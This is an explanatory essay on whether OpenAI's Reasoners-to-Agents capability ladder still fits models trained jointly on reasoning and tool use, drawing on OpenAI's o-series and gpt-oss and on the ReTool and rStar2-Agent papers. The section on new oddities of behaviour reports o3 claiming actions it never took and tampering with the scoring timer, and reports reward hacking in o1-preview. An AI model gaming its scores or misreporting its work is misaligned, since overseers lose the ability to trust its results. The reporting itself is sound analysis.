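# Joint training of reasoning and tool use, and whether AGI capability ladders have separable rungs

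## The five-level ladder and four meanings of "separable"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for software that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Because nobody has a settled test for it, several companies and research groups have drawn up capability ladders, which rank AI progress as a series of ordered stages. One of the best known comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Two of its neighbouring rungs are "Reasoners", systems that solve hard problems, and "Agents", systems that carry out work by taking actions. Since 2025, however, many leading models have learned to reason while running searches and programs, so they learn to think and act in the same training run. Whether the ladder therefore misdescribes how these abilities develop depends on what it means to call two rungs separable, and the word has at least four meanings here.

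### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its levels to staff at an all-hands meeting in July 2024, and a spokesperson described them to the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* gives the fuller account. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the one-line definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced.

| Level | Name | One-line definition (Axios) | Fuller description (Bloomberg) |
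|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people, the kind available in mid-2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
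| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. Bloomberg reported that senior leaders had created the scale and considered it a work in progress, which they might change after feedback from employees, investors and the board, so conclusions should not depend heavily on its exact wording. The scale does not place AGI at any level. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI arrives at level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6.

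Level 2 compares the system with a human who "doesn't have access to any tools", by which OpenAI presumably meant aids such as a calculator, a search engine or a computer. The more natural reading is that the system must also work without tools. Read strictly, the condition restricts only the human, so a machine with a search engine might qualify by beating a person without one, which would be an odd test of reasoning. If neither side may use tools, the definitions themselves separate reasoning from tool use. Level 2 covers what a system can do by thought alone, and outside action begins at level 3. A system that solves doctoral problems only when it can run code then has no obvious place on the ladder. It fails level 2 because it needs tools, and it may be far from the several days of independent work that level 3 requires.

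Level 3 also has a wording problem. A chatbot that books a table meets the one-line definition because it has taken an action, but to meet the fuller description it would have to keep taking actions for days. The choice of wording can change which of the two rungs comes first.

### What a model learns in one training run

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and computing again. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

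A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely in this way, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI unveiled its first, o1, code-named Strawberry, in September 2024. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported that o1 could plan its approach and try several before answering, whereas GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, began its answer at once.

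A tool call is text, such as a search query or a few lines of code, that a model writes in an agreed format for outside software to run. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by making tool calls and responding to the results. For example, an agent asked which of two bridges is longer, and by how much, might note that it needs both lengths, search for them, find one in feet and the other in metres, run a conversion and then answer. A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer.

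Reinforcement learning on trajectories needs only a little mathematics. Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its score, θ for the parameters and y_t for the t-th token that the model itself wrote. The simplest version of the method moves θ in the direction

$$R(\tau)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{all the text before } y_t).$$

The gradient inside the sum is the change in the parameters that would make the token y_t more likely in that place, and the score scales that change. The sum covers every token the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its search queries. It usually leaves out tool results, because the model did not write them. This is joint training because a good final answer reinforces both the reasoning and the tool calls that led to it, in one step and in the same parameters.

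### DeepMind's separate scale for autonomy

Eight months before OpenAI's meeting, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a rather different scheme, the "Levels of AGI". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well the system does next to adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th and "superhuman" better than all of them, while "emerging" covers systems that roughly match an unskilled person. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard, and it takes just two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, comes out as superhuman and narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 comes out as emerging and general. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have objected that two values are too few,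 according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and use five grades of generality instead.)

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale from capability, with six levels that run from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to "AI as an Agent". In their account, greater capability "unlocks" greater autonomy but does not determine it, because designers and users may choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the framework the same way, with autonomy as a separate dimension and not a condition of the performance and generality rating. The two schemes therefore place agents at very different levels. OpenAI makes "agent" the third of its five levels, while Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with a virtuoso or superhuman general system.

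The DeepMind ratings do not place reasoning before action, so joint training leaves them largely unaffected. Morris and colleagues did care about the order in which systems acquire particular skills, and worried, for example, that strong chemistry skills might arrive before sound ethical reasoning. But they treated that order as something to investigate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, has no stages. It proposes scoring a system on ten cognitive faculties against a broad sample of adults and reporting the resulting profile. Reasoning is one of the ten. Tool use falls under "generation", the ability to produce outputs, and planning falls under "executive functions".

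### Four claims a ladder may carry

Someone who puts Reasoners below Agents may be claiming any of the following.

- The order claim: systems reach the lower rung earlier in time than the higher one.
- The dependence claim: no system can reach the higher rung without the lower one.
- The separate-production claim: developers can reach the lower rung by training that does not also produce the higher one.
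- The separate-measurement claim: testers can score the abilities that the two rungs name apart from each other.

Learning to drive a manual car shows how the four meanings of "separable" differ. Steering is the lower rung and changing gear is the higher. Most learners can keep the car in its lane some lessons before they can change gear smoothly, so the order claim holds. The dependence claim fails, because a pupil whose instructor holds the wheel could master the gears without learning to steer. Separate production holds even if every lesson at a driving school trains both skills at once, because someone who learns in an automatic car ends up able to steer well but not to change gear. As for measurement, an examiner can mark the two skills separately, although a botched gear change that makes the car lurch may also lower the steering mark.

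The claims are not wholly independent. If the higher rung requires the lower one, no system can reach the higher rung first, so dependence implies order. The reverse doesn't follow, since toasters came before televisions but televisions don't depend on them.

OpenAI's own remarks in 2024 combine several of these claims. On 18 September, a week after the company unveiled o1, CEO Sam Altman told an audience at a T-Mobile event that moving from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while, but that he was excited about level 2 because "it enables level three relatively quickly", as Axios reported. His remark combines an order claim with a forecast that the gap between levels 2 and 3 would be relatively short. "Enables" also hints at dependence but doesn't establish it, since one thing can enable another without being necessary for it. In Tom's Guide's account of the same event, *ChatGPT is upgrading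 itself*, reasoning models lead to agents, and agents then lead to systems that innovate.

Altman discussed the levels again soon afterwards at OpenAI's developer conference, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). He had told the T-Mobile audience that o1 was taking OpenAI to the beginning of level 2. Now he said that the company had "clearly" reached it, and that making the model "very agent like" was the one next step. This assumes that OpenAI had just produced a Reasoner without producing an Agent, which is an example of the separate-production claim. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, was firmer that agents depend on reasoning. He said that o1 and its successors "are going to be what makes this possible", because a model could finally break hard problems into simpler ones and act on them. In the same conversation, Altman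 said that the right framework was "just this one exponential", which is hard to reconcile with rungs of any kind.

Weil's claim is not obviously true of people. Many people run a shop for years, planning and acting on their own for far longer than several days, but can't solve problems at doctoral level. They certainly need some reasoning. So the dependence claim is more plausible in a weak form (agents need a fair amount of reasoning) than in the strong form the levels suggest (agents must pass level 2 first), and evidence for the weak form should not count as evidence for the strong one.

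### The joint-training argument

The case against the ladder can now go into numbered steps.

1. A ladder with Reasoners below Agents implies that developers can bring a system to "Reasoners" by training that does not also produce an agent.
2. Since 2025 many leading reasoning models have acquired their reasoning through reinforcement learning with search, code execution and other tools, OpenAI's o3 being the first prominent case.
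3. In such a run each update changes the same parameters for reasoning and for tool use, because the score attaches to the whole trajectory.
4. Such a run therefore produces the two abilities together.
5. So "Reasoners" and "Agents" are not separate stages of production, and a ladder that presents them as such misdescribes how the capabilities arise.

Step 1 is the separate-production claim, and step 5 contradicts it. The other claims are mostly unaffected. The argument doesn't concern dates, so systems may still have solved doctoral problems before any of them could work alone for days. Good tool use may still depend on good reasoning, which would make training them together sensible and might even explain the practice. Abilities that develop together may also still be scored separately.

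Even against separate production, the argument has two gaps. First, step 4 does not follow from step 3, because two abilities can share parameters and updates without both improving. Training on one kind of task may improve another (transfer) or damage it (interference), and the formula above does not settle which will happen. Second, joint lessons at the driving school do not show that nobody could learn to steer in an automatic. Refuting the separate-production claim outright would require evidence that training in reasoning alone keeps producing competent agents, or that attempts to train reasoning without tools keep failing to reach level 2. Without further evidence, steps 2 and 3 support only the more modest claim that the ladder no longer describes the usual route. That would still matter to anyone who reads the ladder as a forecast and expects a pause between the arrival of good reasoners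 and the arrival of good agents.

A defender of the ladder can grant all of this and reply that rungs describe what deployed systems can do, however they were trained. The reply has respectable support. Morris and colleagues made "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles for defining AGI, and they require only a demonstration, not deployment. Burnell and colleagues ask what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about the mechanism. OpenAI's definitions also mention only what systems can do.

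This works as a defence of the ladder as a scoreboard, but a scoreboard gives no reason to expect level 3 soon after level 2. Altman and Weil expected that because of what they thought reasoning would do for agents. A defender who drops all claims about how capabilities are produced to answer the joint-training argument cannot then use those claims to make forecasts.

The reply also makes the ladder depend entirely on separate measurement, which is less reliable than it looks. Burnell and colleagues think that isolating a model from its surrounding tools will become increasingly impractical, partly because companies often do not disclose how their systems work internally and partly because the components "may not even be easily separable". They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. But a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search if the system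 can look the events up, and the only general remedy they offer is to give the human comparison group the same tools. At Level 2, testers who remove the tools score a version of the system that few people use, while testers who keep them get a reasoning score that includes some tool use. In 2023, Morris and colleagues left open how tests should treat tools, and suspected that the answer might vary by task.

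### Double dissociation as a test

Even if testers obtain separate scores, they must decide what pattern of scores would show that two abilities are distinct. Psychologists who study brain injury have long faced this question, and their favoured evidence is a double dissociation, in which one patient has ability A without ability B and another has B without A. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the term to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who explained in 1955 that one patient is not enough, because a patient who does well on one task and badly on another may just find the second task harder. If somebody with a brain injury can read common words but not rare ones, nobody concludes that the brain has two reading systems. Similarly, a model that passes mathematics examinations may fail at week-long projects just because the projects are harder.

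One of Davies' cases comes very close to a capability ladder, with two rungs and a claim that the higher depends on the lower. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory held that new information passes through short-term memory on its way into long-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs, and more. A patient known as HM, who had undergone surgery on both temporal lobes, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The theory could explain his case as a loss of the additional things that long-term memory needs. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the patient KF, who could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet learned new material for the long term normally. Shallice later said that when Warrington first told him of the case, he answered that it was theoretically impossible. The case shifted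 opinion towards theories in which new information has a separate route into long-term memory.

A Reasoner that cannot act is an HM for OpenAI's ladder, since the ladder allows for systems that reach level 2 but go no further. An Agent that falls short of level 2 would be a KF and would count against the dependence claim.

Two models' scores can rule out a single underlying ability only if each model beats the other on one of the tests. In an invented example, model X scores 70 on closed-book mathematics and 40 on agent tasks, while model Y scores 20 and 30. This looks like a double dissociation because X does better at mathematics and Y does better at agent tasks. But X beats Y on both tests, so X may simply have more of a single ability, with mathematics scores falling faster than agent scores as that ability shrinks. If model Z scores 50 on mathematics and 60 on agent tasks, X beats Z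 at mathematics and Z beats X at agent tasks. No single ability can produce that pattern if having more of it never lowers a score. Shallice drew this distinction for patients, and Davies considers the comparison between patients on each task crucial.

Even a clean cross-over is not proof, because, as Davies mainly argues, the reasoning runs from a pattern to its best explanation, and other explanations remain possible. For instance, both tasks might use the same two components, with one task depending more on the first and the other more on the second. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already pointed out that one can construct single processes that mimic a double dissociation. The objection most relevant to AI comes from Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, who built an artificial neural network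 with a single mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations in the tails of an ordinary bell curve of performance. Language models are also neural networks, and there are so many models and tests that some pairs will cross over by luck, so a single pair picked from a large table of results is not convincing evidence.

A model can be able to use tools even if the product built on it lacks that feature. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's products appeared to show a double dissociation, with one model reasoning without tools and another using tools without extended reasoning. A recap of OpenAI's developer conference in the Latent Space episode lists function calling, the feature that lets a model make tool calls, among the things OpenAI was still adding to o1. At the same conference, a voice assistant that replied in real time, without o1's long deliberation, telephoned a seller and ordered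 400 chocolate-covered strawberries. But o1 had already shown some of the ability that its product lacked. Axios noted that in a security test described in OpenAI's safety report on o1, the machine the model was supposed to attack had stopped running, so o1 scanned the network and found the information it needed on another machine.

AI researchers have an advantage over neuropsychologists. No two patients had the same brain before their injuries, so the study of single cases has to assume that their minds had the same basic structure. With a language model, researchers can take two identical copies, train one on reasoning alone and the other on tool use alone, and compare each with the common starting point. A cross-over between such copies would be direct evidence for the separate-production claim. A cross-over between two companies' finished products is much weaker evidence about training,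 because the products also differ in data, size and much else. It is mainly evidence about whether the two abilities can get separate scores.

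## OpenAI's o1 and o3: tools enter the training of a reasoning model

OpenAI has published no such comparison between identical copies of a model. But its launch posts and system cards (the safety reports published with its models) show roughly when tools entered the training of its reasoning models, and they include one fairly clear case of a reasoning model that came before tool training.

### o1-preview and o1

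The first release, o1-preview, could not yet browse the web or accept files, according to OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024). OpenAI expected GPT-4o to be more capable for many common purposes in the near term, and it planned to keep developing the GPT series alongside the o1 series.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training as reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. The account of training does not mention tools. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full version of o1, then still in development, solved 74.4%. The full version also beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science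 questions, although OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than those experts in every respect.

OpenAI says in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that it trained o1 to use external tools, especially to write and run code, but did not train o1-preview to run code or edit files. The paper and OpenAI's 2024 post give o1 the same rating, 1,673, on the programming contest site Codeforces, so they seem to describe the same model. If so, the post reported the model's scores without mentioning its tool training. That is a good reason not to infer much from what OpenAI's later documents leave out.

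o1-preview is therefore the clean case, and it supports the separate-production claim, at least for the stage of training that follows pretraining. It is harder to tell whether its training also produced some of an agent's ability. OpenAI reports that o1-preview improved on GPT-4o by 8.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. But because o1-preview had no training with the relevant tools, OpenAI ran it inside Agentless, a program that takes a model through a fixed series of steps. The model had to reason well about code, while the program determined what happened next. The gain is evidence that reasoning helps with software work, but it provides very little evidence about whether training in reasoning teaches a model to act.

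### Deep research

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of the forthcoming o3 trained on tasks requiring a browser and Python, with the same reinforcement-learning methods as o1. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the model learned from these tasks to search, click, scroll, run calculations, and reason through large numbers of websites. A second reasoning model graded its attempts against either a known correct answer or a marking scheme. This is joint training because the same runs taught the model to use these tools and to interpret what it found.

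The launch post includes part of a trajectory. The question is about a 2012 article in the journal *Scientific Reports*, which the model must identify partly by a word that the article does not contain. Short summaries of the model's reasoning alternate with searches and page visits. One summary includes the possibility that a page has blocked access and the option of looking for a cached copy. The model later narrows the search to a particular conference.

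The work on browsing tasks grew out of earlier research on reasoning, however. In Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, Fulford, one of the product's two leads, recalls that the team had already seen training on mathematics, science and coding carry over to other fields. They then wondered what would happen if they trained directly on tasks from people's daily lives. So although the run trained both abilities together, a defender of the ladder could fairly call it a second stage.

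The scores also don't show how much the new training improved reasoning. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, compared with 9.1% for o1. But deep research had a browser and Python during the test, and some of the gain must come from looking things up.

### o3 and o4-mini

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI extended the approach to its general-purpose reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI says in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it trained both models through reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them. They could combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search, Python and image generation.

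OpenAI's own example is the question of how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The company names the tools that o3 might use. With some invented details, an attempt could go like this:

1. The model reasons that it needs last summer's consumption and some basis for a forecast, and searches for public utility data.
2. The results stop in July. It notices the gap and searches again, for August's figures and for a temperature outlook.
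3. It writes a Python program to produce the forecast. The result is absurdly high, so it rereads the sources, finds that two of them use different units, and corrects the program.
4. It draws a chart and explains which factors account for most of the expected change.

The model bases its second search on its reasoning about the first one's results, and it has to run the program before it can reason about the units. OpenAI has not said whether it scored such attempts by the final answer alone.

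o3 takes some actions only to help it think. For example, it can crop or rotate a photograph to read it better. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI describes an early o3 that checks a fast solution by also writing a slow, simple one, running both and comparing the outputs. An earlier system, o1-ioi, relied on an elaborate procedure that engineers had designed by hand to test and select solutions, and it scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. On the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions each, o3 scored 395.64 without that procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI says that o3's checking strategy emerged from reinforcement learning. Checking one's work is ordinarily considered reasoning, and o3 does it partly through tool calls, so a test that takes away the tools also removes part of the reasoning.

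With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the 2025 AIME problems on the first attempt, and o3 solved 98.4%. OpenAI warned against comparing these figures with scores from models without tools, because access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find one by trying every case. The scores are good evidence that the models use Python effectively, but on their own they don't show that training with Python made either model better at mathematics.

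That would require training the same starting model by the same amount without tools, then testing both versions with and without them. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It says that training with tools improved results on academic benchmarks and real-world tasks, but also that o3's development involved ten times as much training computation and ten times as much reasoning when answering. Either change could account for much of the gain over o1. OpenAI knows how it trained the models, so its statement is good evidence of that, but it is much weaker evidence of what the tools contributed.

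Joint training also did not bring o3 to both rungs at once. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini summarises tests by METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. For o3, that length was about an hour and a half, while OpenAI's fuller description of level 3 calls for several days of work. The two quantities are not quite the same, since METR measures the length of the task and OpenAI describes how long the system acts, but the gap is wide enough that the order claim still holds.

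The launch post ends with a plan to combine the "specialized reasoning capabilities" of the o-series with the conversational ability and tool use of the GPT series. This wording is slightly odd, since the post is about reasoning models that had just learned to use tools. It suggests that OpenAI still thought of reasoning and tool use as strengths it had developed separately and was now combining.

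### New oddities of behaviour

Soon after the launch, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* that the new kind of training had made the model behave in strange new ways. It searched the web even when he had not switched search on. More seriously, the research group Transluce found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Lambert links such behaviour to over-optimization, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its attempts are scored. He writes that the first reasoning models learned mainly to get mathematics and code right, whereas o3 also learned to use tools to find and handle information. He guesses that training rewarded successful tool calls and occasionally counted a fake one as real.

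This is an outsider's guess, and OpenAI's own figures fit it only loosely. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o1 16%. OpenAI notes that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and incorrect, and says the cause needs more research. METR also found o3 gaming its scores in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. But *Learning to reason with LLMs* had already reported reward hacking in o1-preview, the version not trained to execute code or edit files, so tools may simply have given o3 more opportunities for it.

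Imaginary actions are more relevant to the question of separability, because they suggest that habits of acting carry over into a model's reasoning. Two months earlier, testers had noticed something similar in deep research, whose chain of thought contained hallucinations about tools it could use. Neither observation had a control, so the link to joint training is plausible but unproven.

### gpt-oss: one set of parameters, with and without tools

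In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains OpenAI's plainest statement about joint training. It reports that reinforcement learning similar to o3's taught the models both to reason and to use tools. OpenAI trained the models to work with or without tools and tested them both ways. The table below shows the larger model's results on the 2025 AIME, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

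| Reasoning effort | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 45% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 58% |
| High | 92.5% | 97.9% | 72% |

At high effort the model solves more than 90% of the problems without tools, so testers can get a reasoning score from a jointly trained model. As the model thinks longer, tools add fewer percentage points to its score, which suggests that reasoning substitutes for them. But tools also remove a larger share of the remaining errors, which suggests that the model uses them better when it thinks longer. The table isn't enough to choose between these interpretations, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise.

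In OpenAI's other results, tools did not always help. They barely changed the larger model's score on GPQA Diamond at high effort (80.1% without, 80.9% with), and at low effort they lowered the smaller model's Codeforces rating from 1,366 to 1,251. More reasoning did not always raise scores on agent tasks either. When the smaller model went from medium to high effort, its score on a simulated retail service desk rose from 47.3% to 54.8%, but its score on the airline version fell from 42.6% to 38.0%, though that single drop may be noise.

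A model trained with tools can still try to call them when none are available. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026), a study by outside researchers, gave one of the gpt-oss models 651 passages of reasoning without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call anyway. The most frequent was a command for running programs in a container, at 4.8%, followed by one for listing the files in a code repository, at 3.4%. These rates are low, but the researchers conclude that the model was trying to call tools from its training. A score without tools therefore shows what a jointly trained model can do unaided, not how well the same model would reason if OpenAI had trained it on reasoning alone.

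### Statements about current models

OpenAI's more recent descriptions are less specific than the one for gpt-oss. The GPT-5 card says that OpenAI trained the "thinking" versions to reason through reinforcement learning, much as it had said of the o-series. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it credits to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and describes as state of the art in browsing and computer use. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists web search, a code interpreter, a command line and computer use among the supported tools. A model that does all this well was very probably trained with tools. But the launch statement is also consistent with OpenAI having taught reasoning first and tool use afterwards, or having trained separate models and merged what they learned.

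Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also reports results without specifying the training method. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the largest gains over the previous model came in agentic coding, computer use and long knowledge-work tasks. It lists mathematical and scientific reasoning as a separate area of testing, so the company still finds it useful to measure such reasoning separately. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text. That phrase could cover school mathematics or a long coding job with dozens of tool calls.

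Outside reviewers have complained about the lack of detail. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), in a passage that must have been added later, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed technical details of the o-series, and instead describes the methods published for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquires training data, and quotes the o3 and o4-mini system card as evidence.

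## ReTool and rStar2-Agent: learning to reason by running code

Other research groups have published joint-training runs in enough detail to follow a single attempt from the question to the change in the parameters. Two of the clearest accounts describe ReTool, from ByteDance, and rStar2-Agent, from Microsoft Research. Each group trained one of Alibaba's publicly downloadable Qwen models on competition mathematics with a single tool, a Python interpreter.

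### One attempt, from question to reward

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's attempt at a math problem. The model has to find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some whole number n, and then the smallest n that works for that prime.

1. The model reasons that it needs p first, writes a program that searches for p and the matching n, and ends its turn.
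2. The surrounding software finds the tool call, runs the program and adds the result to the text: 17 and 110.
3. The model decides to check this. It writes a second program to test whether 110⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, the square of 17, and the software adds the result, "True".
4. The model answers 110.

If a program crashes, the error message goes into the text instead, and the model can try again. A checker then compares the final answer with the known one. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the steps along the way earn nothing. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of +1 and −1, and deliberately gives no extra credit for code that runs.

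Feng and colleagues mask the tool results, leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to predict what the interpreter prints. The results still affect what the model learns, because they stay in the text and the model's next tokens depend on them.

### How GRPO assigns credit

rStar2-Agent learned through a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times and the training procedure scores each attempt against the group's average. If attempt i in a group of G earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

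$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Suppose, to invent an example, that the model tries the prime-number problem four times:

- In attempt 1 its first program crashes. It repairs the program, gets 17 and 110, and answers 110.
- In attempt 2 it works without code and makes a slip in the arithmetic.
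- In attempt 3 it writes a perfect program straight away but then answers 17, the prime.
- In attempt 4 it runs out of tokens before it answers.

The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Dividing scales them to about +1.73 and −0.58 and keeps their ratio the same.

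Every token the model wrote in attempt 1 gets the same +0.75, whether it belongs to a thought or a tool call, including the program that crashed. The perfect program in attempt 3 gets −0.25, like everything else the model wrote in that attempt. The update doesn't identify which step earned the reward. Training can still work because it covers thousands of groups, and good programs appear more often in attempts that succeed. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

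The advantages enter the objective J, which training tries to increase:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\Big),\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over questions and sampled groups, J_i is the contribution of attempt i, q is the question, o_i is attempt i, |o_i| is its length in tokens, o_{i,t} is its t-th token, and o_{i,<t} is everything before that token, including tool results. π_θ is the probability the model gives the token under its current parameters θ, and π_θold is the probability under the parameters that produced the attempt. Their ratio ρ measures how much more likely the token has become since then. With masking, the sum over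 t skips the tool results and |o_i| counts only the model's own tokens.

At the start of an update ρ equals 1, and each token contributes A_i times the gradient of its log-probability, which is the basic reinforcement-learning rule with the advantage in place of the raw score. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε so that one batch of attempts cannot change the model too sharply. Shang and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28, so if a token in a successful attempt starts with a probability of 50%, raising it above 64% brings no further benefit. Standard GRPO also subtracts β·D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), a penalty with weight β for drifting from a reference copy of the model, π_ref. Shang and colleagues removed this penalty to let the model explore new ways of using tools.

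Although every token gets equal credit, the update changes some more than others, because a token the model was already almost certain to write can't become much more likely. In a sample of 64 trajectories, Shang and colleagues found that the model was usually confident while writing code, which they attribute to the large amount of Python in its pretraining. It was least certain at turning points in its reasoning and when interpreting what a program had returned. If those trajectories are typical, much of the update's effect is on the reasoning around the tool calls.

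Rewarding whole attempts also reinforces faulty tool calls in attempts that succeed. Under plain GRPO, the share of faulty tool calls within correct attempts fell at first and then levelled off, at about 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model. To reduce these errors, Shang and colleagues changed which attempts the model learned from, while still basing the reward only on the answer. They sampled 32 attempts at each problem and trained on 16. They kept a random half of the failures, and half of the successes, favouring those with fewer tool errors and cleaner formatting. To encourage tool use, they treated a success without any tool calls as if half its calls had failed.

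### ReTool and its text-only counterpart

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, in two stages. For the first, a "cold start", they collected written solutions to mathematics problems and used human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to remove invalid ones. They then automatically rewrote the solutions, replacing hand calculations with code and its output and leaving the rest of the reasoning, including dead ends, unchanged. The model learned to imitate the rewritten solutions that had correct answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method with the same clipped objective. PPO usually estimates advantages with a second model rather than a group average.

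They also trained the same starting model without an interpreter, beginning from a text-only cold start. The AIME results were as follows.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Cold start with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only cold start, then 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Cold start with code, then 400 steps of reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 49.3% |

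This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of tools in training than anything OpenAI has published. It doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the model trained with an interpreter also had one during the test. The 27-point gap on AIME 2024 therefore combines whatever the model learned in training with the benefit of using an interpreter on the test.

The text-only baseline was also fairly weak. Shang and colleagues list a text-only run called VAPO, also on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that reached 60.4% on AIME 2024. Compared with that score, most of ReTool's lead disappears, although VAPO needed more than 5,000 steps, so tools may still greatly reduce the training needed. This comparison is more favorable to the separate-production claim than Feng and colleagues' own.

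Reasoning and tool use changed together during the 400 steps. Responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, the share that contained code rose to nearly 98%, and the average amount of code grew almost fivefold. The model also began to repair its own programs, although the cold-start data had no examples designed to teach this. In one case, a program crashed because it called a function that the model had defined only in an earlier snippet. The model wrote "Oops", explained the mistake and ran a corrected version. That behaviour would be hard to assign to one rung, since diagnosing the error is reasoning and running the program again is an action.

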